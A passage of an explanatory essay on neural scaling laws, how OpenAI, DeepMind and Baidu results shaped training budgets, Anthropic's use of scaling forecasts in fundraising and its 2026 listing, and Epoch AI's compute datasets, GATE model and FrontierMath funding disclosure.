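| 10 times more | 54 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 32 billion parameters, 630 billion tokens |
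| 100 times more | 290 billion parameters, 690 billion tokens | 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens |

Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the difference to the learning rate, a setting that controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and the model does best when the rate reaches its minimum as the data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models. They measured the loss at 20 billion tokens partway through these runs, when the learning rate was still too high, so the results were worse than those of a run planned to end there. This helped tilt the advice toward model size. Kaplan and colleagues also relied heavily on very small models, many with under 100 million parameters, and the best model size doesn't follow a perfectly straight line from those to larger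 models.

DeepMind tested the new advice with Chinchilla, a model that used the same compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It also beat the 63.4% that competitive forecasters had predicted for June 2023.

Chinchilla also cost about a quarter as much to run as Gopher, because it had a quarter of the parameters. That saving recurs every time a customer uses the model. The result also made large collections of good text more valuable to developers, since by DeepMind's estimates a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on around 4 trillion tokens, over ten times as many as GPT-3 was. Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to make better use of a fixed budget, and gave no safety reason for the work. Any investment it encouraged was therefore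 not a spillover from safety research, except insofar as they were building on the OpenAI paper.

### Did rivals follow the paper or the product?

Hoffmann and colleagues also provide the best evidence that competitors acted on the 2020 results. After describing the power law that Kaplan and colleagues found, they write, "As a result, the field has been training larger and larger models". They were describing their own field from a rival laboratory, and several had worked on Gopher.

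The mistake in the OpenAI advice makes it possible to check this. A developer that had carefully measured the best division for itself should have ended up near 20 tokens per parameter. The large models of the period were nowhere near that:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
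| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

It seems likely that OpenAI's work influenced how these companies spent their training budgets, because they all made the same mistake. A shared correct choice would be weaker evidence of influence, since they could more easily have reached it independently. The table doesn't show whether they copied the scaling paper or just GPT-3, since both would have led them to the same choice, and Hoffmann and colleagues mention both. Vanity could have had a similar effect, because a record number of parameters makes a better announcement than a record number of tokens.

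*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* makes the broader claim that institutions started producing large models because scaling laws were predictable and because the models could improve products such as search engines. Its evidence is the burst of similar models about a year after GPT-3. Five of the ten people who wrote the 2020 scaling paper, including Kaplan and Amodei, also worked on this one. They were in a good position to know why OpenAI scaled up, but they had no special access to decisions at Huawei or Naver, and they might overrate the influence of their own research.

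Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, offered an explanation for that delay in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He argued that GPT-3's abilities came from scale and would keep growing with it. In his view, Google Brain and DeepMind had much greater resources than OpenAI but lacked its conviction that scale would work. On this account, OpenAI's rivals didn't believe the formulas until they saw a working model.

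Practical constraints could also explain the delay. Training a model of this size takes a large team of people with different skills, and one participant in the expert discussion of GPT-3 compared it to a large particle accelerator experiment. Companies also announce models well after starting work on them, so a company convinced on the day GPT-3 appeared might still have needed most of a year to respond. The delay is consistent with Branwen's account of what rivals believed, but it doesn't show that he was right.

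The first models that imitated GPT-3 were cheap by later standards. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* lists about nine comparable models, and if each cost roughly as much as GPT-3, their training compute cost tens of millions of dollars in total.

### Baidu's earlier result

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported that performance improves predictably with scale two years before the OpenAI paper came out. The researchers, who worked at the Chinese search company Baidu, trained models on a small slice of a dataset, often 0.1%, then kept roughly doubling the slice and looked for the best model size each time. Error fell as a power law in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. The experiments took as much computing as one graphics chip could do in about 50 years.

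Their reasons were openly commercial. They hoped to direct development toward the most valuable product improvements, and described larger datasets and more computing as a lower-risk complement to searching for new designs. A developer could use the curves to estimate the cost of reaching a target accuracy, and a chipmaker could use them to predict what its customers would need. Their work, which involved no safety team, already contained almost the whole argument that scaling laws reduce the risk of investment.

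Amodei had also worked at Baidu. He was first author of a 2016 speech-recognition paper, cited by Hestness and colleagues, in which errors fell as a power law with more training data. So he had seen the pattern in product research before he set up OpenAI's safety team.

It's less clear that the Baidu paper would have led anyone to build GPT-3. Its exponents made language look like a poor investment. Doubling the data cut a word-level language model's loss by only about 4.5%, but cut image classification errors by 19%. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need far more data to improve significantly. The paper also gave no formula for compute. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) notes that the Baidu work established a power law for data but didn't let anyone predict how a specified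 model would perform. The 2019 paper offers a formula covering both model size and data.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge the Baidu research as perhaps the closest to their own, but the two groups disagreed about proportions. Baidu found that the best model size grew more slowly than the dataset, while OpenAI found that data could grow more slowly than the model. DeepMind's later result fell between the two. Baidu and OpenAI were asking slightly different questions, since Baidu looked for the best model for a given dataset and OpenAI for the best use of a given amount of compute. Still, a rival following Baidu would probably have trained a larger model on much more text, which is another reason to think that the developers who trained their 2021 models on too little data were following OpenAI.

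By early 2020, at least three groups had found predictable scaling, so someone would very likely have published a compute formula soon even without OpenAI's safety team. It is less likely that another group would have built a model like GPT-3 as soon. Baidu had the central finding in 2017 and the money to act on it, but it announced a model of that size only after OpenAI did. If the safety team brought forward investment in language models, it probably did so mainly by helping to build GPT-3.

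### Pretraining in 2025 and 2026

Developers now call this first stage of learning from text "pretraining", to distinguish it from later training. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, more than 100 times the level at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to fail. At 10^26 FLOP, their compute formula predicts a loss of about 1.3, well below the 1.7 that they thought might be the lowest possible on natural language, so the original equation is unsuitable for planning a modern run.

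The 2020 papers' method of fitting curves has held up better than their specific estimates. A developer can still fit a new curve to its current design and data, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) warns against treating any exponent as a universal constant, because the estimates depend on the model and on how researchers fit the curve. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters also varies. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate DeepMind's result, cites later research in which better data lowered that ratio.

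Commercial developers often have reason to train a smaller model on more data than DeepMind's rule recommends. Compute-optimal training minimizes the compute needed to reach a given loss, but a company with millions of users also pays each time the model answers. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that a smaller model is useful once running costs count, and training one on extra data can save the company money overall. Even DeepMind's rule requires a lot of data. For a model with a trillion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated an optimal budget of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and 21 trillion tokens, which is 15 times as many tokens as Chinchilla used.

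People disagree about how well spending on pretraining still pays off. Benjamin Mann, who helped design GPT-3 and co-founded Anthropic, thinks scaling laws have not slowed down and are even accelerating, according to the host's introduction to *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann*. He has a stake in Anthropic, which sells large models. GPT-4.5 is difficult for both optimists and skeptics to explain, because it followed the scaling laws but was still discontinued.

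Evidence from recent products is also harder to interpret than it was in 2020. Developers now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning after pretraining and for letting models reason longer before they answer, and the 2020 formulas cover neither. An investor who sees a new model do well on a benchmark can't tell from the score whether pretraining loss is still falling as the formulas predict.

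## Anthropic's use of scaling forecasts to raise money

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 to start a company that would study AI safety on large models, and they needed investors to pay for the compute. Four of the seven founders had worked on OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) describes the company as one big bet, from the beginning, that scaling laws would lead to generally useful AI. Its first investors had little to go on besides forecasts and the founders' reputations, while those who bought shares at its stock-market listing in November 2026 could also consider tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

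### Why a safety company wanted the largest models

In a March 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic argued that some safety research requires large, capable models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so nobody could study them in small models. Some safety methods also work only on capable models, including constitutional AI, Anthropic's own technique, in which a model criticizes and revises its answers according to written principles. And if very large models turned out to be dangerous, researchers would need to work with them to produce convincing evidence of it. Large models are expensive to build, so anyone who accepts this argument has to raise a great deal of money.

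In the essay, Anthropic attributed most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to a 250-fold increase in training compute. It guessed that the best models of 2023 used 50 times as much compute as GPT-3, and expected a further 1,000-fold increase within about five years. Many of its staff thought a jump of that size could produce human-level performance on most tasks.

The compute part of this forecast has held up well so far. A 1,000-fold increase in five years is about fourfold a year. Starting from fifty times GPT-3's compute, or 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, growth at that rate would reach 4 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4, released that month, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

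Anthropic acknowledged that research done for safety could speed up the technology it was worried about. So it generally didn't publish its work on capabilities, and it had held back its first Claude model, trained in spring 2022, until the gap with public models had narrowed. It didn't apply these precautions to what it told investors.

### The first backers and FTX

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime funder of research on the dangers of AI, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major donor to AI safety, also took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second round, which raised $580 million in April 2022. He said he was making money to give to causes such as preventing catastrophes, and his companies supplied about $500 million of the round.

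Anthropic was not selling anything at the time of either round. When Amodei announced the second, he said it would let the company explore "the predictable scaling properties of machine learning systems", along with the unpredictable ways abilities and safety problems emerge. So by 2022 scaling research was part of how Anthropic presented itself to investors. But these backers already cared about safety, so scaling research may not be why they invested. Semafor reported in 2023 that Tallinn had invested in AI companies hoping to influence them and had come to think he had failed.

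FTX collapsed in November 2022, and in 2024 its bankruptcy managers sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion, which went to FTX's creditors. Anthropic had received the $500 million from FTX two years before the sale, when it had no product and few other investors were offering that much to an AI safety company. Of the company's early investments, this one seems the most likely to have changed its prospects.

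### The 2023 pitch deck

In April 2023, TechCrunch obtained the slides Anthropic was showing investors for its third funding round. The company wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It planned to build a model, provisionally named Claude-Next, ten times more capable than the strongest existing AI, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. Training would take on the order of 10^25 FLOP, using tens of thousands of chips.

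That compute figure, 10^25 FLOP, was only about 31 times GPT-3's compute and probably less than GPT-4's, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25. TechCrunch described it as several orders of magnitude more than the biggest models of the day used, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 about three weeks before the report. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic also guessed that the best models of 2023 were above 10^25 FLOP. The slides may have been older than that essay, and "on the order of" could cover a run several times larger. Still, an investor who took the figure literally would have been paying for a model of about the same scale as one OpenAI was already selling.

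The $1 billion budget is also far more than a single training run of that size would have cost. An A100, a standard Nvidia training chip of the period, could do at most 312 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 22 million chip-hours, or roughly $45 million at $2 an hour. The rest of the money must have been for experiments, staff and serving customers, unless Anthropic had a much larger run in mind.

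Scaling laws predict a model's loss and don't define what "ten times more capable" would mean. Under the 2020 formula, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and nobody has a formula that converts this into ten times the capability. Anthropic was using people's confidence in predictions of loss to support a much looser prediction about capability.

Anthropic also told investors that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." This race argument gives investors a reason to hurry that a smooth scaling curve does not, because the same compute should train at least as good a model next year, probably for less money.

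Scaling laws don't support the claim of a permanent lead, because returns diminish and a rival can buy the same improvement later. The leader could stay ahead permanently only if its models helped produce their successors, either by bringing in enough revenue to pay for much larger training runs or by doing some of the research.

By late 2026 no company was clearly far ahead of the others. The blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic fell behind OpenAI in practical model quality during the third quarter and regained the lead with Claude Opus 5.5. The 2023 claim was about model generations after 2025 and 2026, so it could still come true, but it did not describe a field where the two leaders keep overtaking each other.

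Anthropic raised $450 million in May 2023, and Amazon committed $8 billion to it by the end of 2024, well above the $5 billion target. No investor is on record as having acted on the deck's forecasts. ChatGPT had come out six months before the May 2023 round closed, and Microsoft had already announced another multi-billion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Investors who wanted a stake in a competing laboratory had few to choose from.

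### Scaling in the prospectus

Anthropic began going public on June 1, 2026, when it confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to regulators. The public version followed on October 26. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* doesn't mention scaling laws, and neither does thezvi in his ten takeaways from a close reading. If Anthropic cites a scaling law in the prospectus, the citation isn't prominent enough for either to have reported it.

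According to thezvi, the business plan instead centers on "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems would build and train their own successors. Anthropic had used this phrase in its essay *When AI builds itself*, where it warned that such self-improvement might make it harder for people to keep control. As thezvi reads the prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. Doing so would fill the gap in the 2023 race argument, because a laboratory whose models speed up its research could extend its lead with each generation.

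The scaling argument is easier to see in the video Anthropic made for investors in November, of which Willison (2026) published a machine transcript. Tom Brown, a co-founder who had worked on GPT-3, explains that Anthropic tracks "total effective compute", its physical computing capacity multiplied by the gains from better methods. He calls these gains compute multipliers. With a fourfold multiplier, the company can train a model that used to need 100 units of compute with 25, or use all 100 to train one that would have needed 400.

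Multipliers combine, so three separate fourfold gains would make each chip as useful as 64 were before. Brown expects Claude eventually to find multipliers by itself, at an increasing rate. His argument assumes that more effective compute makes a model more intelligent, which is a scaling law without an exponent. In the passages Willison quotes, he doesn't say how fast Anthropic has been finding multipliers or how much each one improves a model. Investors therefore can't test his argument against new models, as they could the 2020 formula.

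Anthropic also forecast its potential market by estimating the value of the work that the world's knowledge workers did in 2025, which Mint reports as effectively a $40 trillion opportunity. The company's sales at the end of October were running at about 0.2% of that. The other 99.8% is available only if future models can do most office work, so the estimate depends on a prediction about what those models will be able to do.

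Anthropic's warnings to investors cover about 94 pages. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes its warning that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers are irresponsible. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes another warning, that using AI to speed up the company's research may make capabilities advance faster than safety work can follow. A shareholder is therefore investing in a plan that, if it succeeds, could cause one of the dangers the company lists.

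### Promises to buy compute

Forecasts affect Anthropic's finances most through its contracts for computing capacity. The October filing left the table of contractual obligations blank, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. In an amendment on November 2, Anthropic reported fixed obligations of $895.4 billion and estimated that arrangements without fixed amounts could add $150 billion to $175 billion. The fixed obligations are about 26 times its revenue over the previous twelve months.

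The payment dates make this less alarming. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that $69.8 billion is due within a year of September 30, and $447.5 billion in total by the end of 2030. After the first year, the payments up to 2030 average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion in late October, so it can roughly cover the first year's payments but needs to keep growing to cover the rest. Most of its cloud contracts can't be canceled, but either side can end a $120.5 billion deal with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice.

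Underestimating demand is expensive too. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after a profit in the second. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the loss to capacity bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic seems to have reserved too little in advance. A company in this position will want forecasts of compute and demand whether or not safety researchers publish any.

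### The listing

Anthropic set its share price at $83 on November 18, 2026, above its target range of $70 to $78, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At the offering price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion.

Investors bought 980 million shares for $81.3 billion. About 956 million of these were new, so Anthropic could expect to receive around $79.4 billion. The founders sold most or all of the rest. Seven companies also agreed to buy $26 billion of new shares privately at the same price. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* lists them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All seven make chips or rent out computing power,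 so they too were investing in a customer.

### Revenue and forecasts

In December 2025 Amodei told Fortune that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center. Anthropic's revenue then grew faster than its valuation:

| Date | Value of the company | Annualized revenue | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | $183 billion | about $5.5 billion | 33 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
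| November 2026, at the offering price | $1.5 trillion | about $81 billion | 19 |

The 2025 revenue figure is four times the third quarter's sales. Investors paid less per dollar of existing revenue over time, as one would expect if current sales had become a larger part of the case for investing. But 19 times revenue is still a high price, so buyers must have expected several more years of rapid growth, which depends partly on how much the models improve.

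Investors also reacted when Anthropic disclosed in October that quarterly revenue growth had slowed to 45%, from 144% the quarter before. Reuters reported that some current and prospective investors cut their estimate of the company's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. This is weak evidence of the effect of slower growth alone, because AI shares were falling generally and thezvi saw a drop of only about 4% in prediction markets. Still, no one has reported a similar fall after Amodei called for slower AI development in September.

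Hobart's own change of mind is small evidence in the same direction. He knew about the founders' research but found it hard to take Anthropic seriously because it seemed more cautious and less commercial than OpenAI. The release of two strong models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed his mind.

OpenAI made the scaling argument to investors more openly than Anthropic did. Altman's 2019 draft announcement gave the growth in compute as the reason for taking outside capital. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, he wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He added that the value of each further step in intelligence grows so fast that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. Seven weeks later OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, though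 by then OpenAI also had billions of dollars in revenue. Altman's claim about intelligence resembles a scaling law, but the return on investment depends on his claim about value, for which he offered no comparable measurement.

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, had no revenue and said it would not release a product until it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion within months and another $2 billion in 2025. Sutskever told Reuters that people who repeat the scaling hypothesis neglect to ask what they are scaling, and that he would take a different approach from OpenAI's. His investors were presumably paying for his record as a researcher, and Anthropic's founders might also have been able to raise billions without sales or a published scaling curve.

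### The call to pace the frontier

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, between the confidential draft and the public prospectus. He thought that slowing down might gain a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. If researchers used that time for safety, he wrote, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. thezvi also finds no promise in the prospectus to slow down alone.

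On the day of the listing, Amodei went further, promising that Anthropic would pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety, and would not give in to business or political pressure. His statement was reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic decides for itself when it is confident. Ten days before the listing, it had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, after what it described as rigorous safety tests.

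Critics can fairly say that Anthropic has raised money by describing a race. It told investors in a 2023 slide deck that latecomers would never catch up, and if thezvi is right about the prospectus, it told them in 2026 that it must automate its own research or lose. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, argues that the offering makes sense only to someone who believes Anthropic is about to win a race to superintelligence. He overstates this, because a buyer could simply expect a fast-growing software company to keep growing. But describing a race also gives competitors' investors a reason to spend more. Once TechCrunch published the contents of the private 2023 slides, every rival could use the same argument.

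Anthropic's defenders start from the argument in *Core Views on AI Safety* that other companies would build frontier models anyway, and that a laboratory without such models has less influence over how the industry behaves. OpenAI had tens of thousands of chips and Microsoft's backing before Anthropic wrote its deck, so the deck didn't start the race. There is also some evidence that Anthropic has influence. According to ANI, Altman agreed with the September essay and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. He would have had less reason to respond to a small research group, though a pledge to admit evaluators is much easier to make than a pledge to slow down.

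The defense also depends on whether Anthropic can resist its new shareholders. According to the cover of its prospectus, the founders' company holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Public shareholders therefore can't vote to speed the company up. But its computing contracts still put pressure on it, because Anthropic has to pay its suppliers even if it decides to train more slowly.

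The capital Anthropic raised on expectations of rapid progress could pay for a delay of the length Amodei proposed, as long as the company doesn't commit the money to more compute first. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and private sales should bring the total to about $237 billion. That would cover its reported obligations for a little over two years with no revenue, leaving aside wages and other costs and assuming the payments after the first year are spread evenly.

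## Epoch AI's datasets and their users

OpenAI and Anthropic studied scaling partly to plan their own spending. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, collects data on the whole industry and publishes most of it for free. It began in 2021, when volunteers started recording details of hundreds of machine learning models. Epoch AI says they did this because they thought the field needed more rigor and less hype. Philanthropists who worried about AI risk paid for much of its early work. In April 2025 three of its researchers left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

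### The 2022 recount

In February 2022 Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu and four colleagues published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. The paper covered 123 systems going back to the 1950s and found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months until 2010 and about every six months after that. OpenAI's 2018 analysis, which covered 15 systems, had found a doubling time of 3.4 months.

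The group estimated compute in the same two ways as OpenAI, so the difference had to come from which systems and years they included. To find out which mattered, they split their data at the end of 2017, where OpenAI's chart stopped. These are the doubling times in months:

| Period | All systems | Ordinary systems | Largest systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
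| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| Whole period (largest systems: from late 2015) | 5.7 | 5.7 | 10.7 |

For the period OpenAI studied, the recount includes twice as many systems and nearly reproduces OpenAI's result. The doubling time for the whole period is 5.7 months, longer than the 3.7 and 4.5 months for the two shorter periods. The first period's trend line ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the second's starts twenty times lower, so a single line through all the points has to be flatter than both.

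DeepMind's Go programs explain part of that gap, because OpenAI drew its trend line just after two of them had used unusually large amounts of compute. AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, and AlphaGo Zero doubled that within the year. In the group's data, no other system passed AlphaGo Zero until August 2021.

Sevilla and colleagues preferred to treat the largest systems as a separate trend, which began in late 2015 when a few companies started spending far more than everyone else. The choice matters for hardware planning because over five years, compute grows about 200,000-fold at OpenAI's rate, 1,500-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months, and 50-fold if it doubles every 10.7 months.

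The simple six-month doubling time was the better guide to the frontier. Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest language model of October 2021, used about 10^24 FLOP. Doubling that every 10.7 months would have given 2 × 10^25 by July 2025, and doubling it every 5.7 months would have given 2.4 × 10^26. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10^26. An investor who relied in 2022 on the slower rate, which the researchers preferred, would have prepared for training runs more than 20 times too small.

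### Estimating what companies don't disclose

Most leading developers no longer publish the size of their models or the amount of training data, so Epoch AI often has to work from the hardware. For GPT-4 it relied on leaked reports of about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of their top speed. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second, so the estimate is

25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.34 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations,

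which is close to the 2.1 × 10^25 in Epoch AI's database. If the leak was wrong, the estimate is wrong too.

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they might be. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of about three of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of ten, and a "speculative" one within a factor of thirty. When the frontier grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of three misplaces a model on the trend by about eight months, and an error of a factor of thirty misplaces it by two years. Such errors hardly affect a growth rate measured over a decade, but they make the data a poor way to tell which of two competing companies is ahead.

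Sometimes nothing is known about the hardware either, and Epoch AI has inferred a model's compute from its benchmark scores by comparing it with models whose compute is better documented. Such an estimate can't be used to test whether more compute produces better scores, because it was made by assuming that it does.

Epoch AI also maintains databases of AI chips, chip clusters, investment and data centers. It estimates a data center's power partly from satellite photographs. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on the roof indicate how much power the site can use. Suppliers can use these estimates to see how much capacity a developer is building long before the developer rents it out or announces it.

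In a 2025 study, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, with a median of 50. At the median rate, a company that sold only last year's capability at the market price would need 50 times the sales volume to earn the same revenue. Developers therefore have to keep releasing better models, which investors have to keep funding.

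The Epoch Capabilities Index, which came out in October 2025, combines many benchmarks into one number. No single benchmark works for long, since weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model with C = 2 should score 82% on a benchmark with D = 1 and a = 1.5, and 18% on one with D = 3. Epoch AI searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores at once, and then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

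Readers can use the index to compare models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests. But 10 points on the index have no fixed dollar value, and neither does a fall in loss.

### Power and the 2030 study

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Epoch AI published in August 2024, asked whether anything physical would stop training compute from growing fourfold a year. Sevilla, Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and their co-authors estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030:

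- electric power: 2 × 10^29 FLOP;
- chip production: 9 × 10^29 FLOP;
- training data, including images and video: 2 × 10^30 FLOP;
- latency, the minimum time that data needs to pass through a network at each training step: 3 × 10^31 FLOP.

The tightest constraint sets the limit, so Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible. This is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, a jump Epoch AI compared to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The estimates for all four constraints have wide ranges, and the one for data runs from 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

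Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1, Meta's largest model at the time, which had needed about 27 megawatts. The larger run would use about 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient, low-precision arithmetic to halve the energy needed again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

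Sevilla and colleagues identified electricity as the scarcest input six years ahead, followed by chips, which comes close to telling investors what to buy. But they left open whether developers would choose to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars they thought such a training run would take. Training compute has so far grown as projected. Starting from Grok 4 and growing fourfold a year, it would reach 2.6 × 10^29 FLOP in January 2030.

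### GATE's optimal investment

In March 2025 Epoch AI published GATE, an economic model that addresses the question the 2030 study had left open. In GATE, money buys chips and research, which together produce effective compute, the quantity Anthropic told its investors it tracks. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, which raises output, and some of that output goes back into chips and research. The model solves for the path of investment that makes people best off over time.

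With its default settings, GATE estimates that the best level of AI investment in 2025 is around $25 trillion. That is nearly a quarter of the world's annual output and about as much as the world invests in everything. It is also 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for their Stargate data center project two months before GATE's release.

The number depends on several strong assumptions. The most important is that enough effective compute will eventually automate every task. If so, the potential gain is most of the economy, and it is worth paying a great deal to get there sooner. If some valuable work can't be automated with any amount of compute, the best level of investment falls sharply. The simulated investors also know in advance how much compute full automation takes, whereas real investors have to allow for the possibility that their money is wasted. The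 model in its basic form also leaves out accidents, misuse and loss of control, so money is the only cost of going faster.

"Optimal" here also means best for society, which is not the same as profitable. Competition could pass most of the gains on to customers, so a fund could accept every assumption in GATE and still expect to lose money on an AI developer. Epoch AI offered the model as a way to explore assumptions and cautioned against treating its numbers as forecasts. Nobody invested close to $25 trillion, so if GATE had any effect, it made much smaller sums look modest.

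### Who uses the data

It's easy to find people citing Epoch AI and much harder to find a decision that depended on it.

The best-documented users of Epoch AI's work are those who paid for its services. It sells commissioned research, model evaluations and advice to companies, nonprofits and governments, and lists the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and Stanford University's AI Index among its partners. The 2024 AI Index used Epoch AI's estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million in compute to train and Google's Gemini Ultra $191 million. Governments also need estimates like these to judge which models fall under laws that set a compute threshold.

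The electricity industry has a more direct use for the forecasts. In 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute funded by utilities, estimated that the largest training runs might each draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Utilities plan power stations many years ahead, so a utility that believed this estimate would have reason to build, though the report doesn't commit any utility to doing so.

Investors mostly cite Epoch AI's data. Mary Meeker's venture capital firm BOND used Epoch AI's growth rates for compute and training data in its 2025 report on AI trends, and bank analysts reprint Epoch AI's charts in notes to clients. A chart in such a document might have persuaded someone, or it might just illustrate a decision the firm had already made. BOND had plenty of other evidence, including how fast people were adopting ChatGPT.

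A laboratory knows its own training compute, so it needs Epoch's estimates less than other users do, though it may well look up those for its rivals. The clearest decision by a laboratory involving Epoch was OpenAI's purchase of a benchmark.

Some investors use Epoch AI's numbers indirectly, through forecasts by other writers, perhaps without having heard of Epoch AI. Sevilla has pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very fast progress, rely heavily on its work, although he disagrees with them.

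### Funders and FrontierMath

Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety research, gave Epoch AI nearly $2 million in 2022 and about $6.9 million in 2023. Sevilla says he co-founded the group to get more evidence about AI and AI risk. Safety was therefore at least part of the motive for the early work, and any investment that work encouraged was at least partly a side effect. Epoch AI now describes itself as neutral toward any agenda and wants its research to be useful to everyone "from governments to entrepreneurs". It publishes all its research by default, so chip investors and regulators get the same figures at the same time.

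In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very difficult mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models of the time solved under 2% of them. On December 20 OpenAI reported that its unreleased o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch AI did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until after that announcement, when it revised its paper. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

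Some of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement when they contributed. In January 2025 Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that Epoch AI should have been more open. Its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have bargained harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

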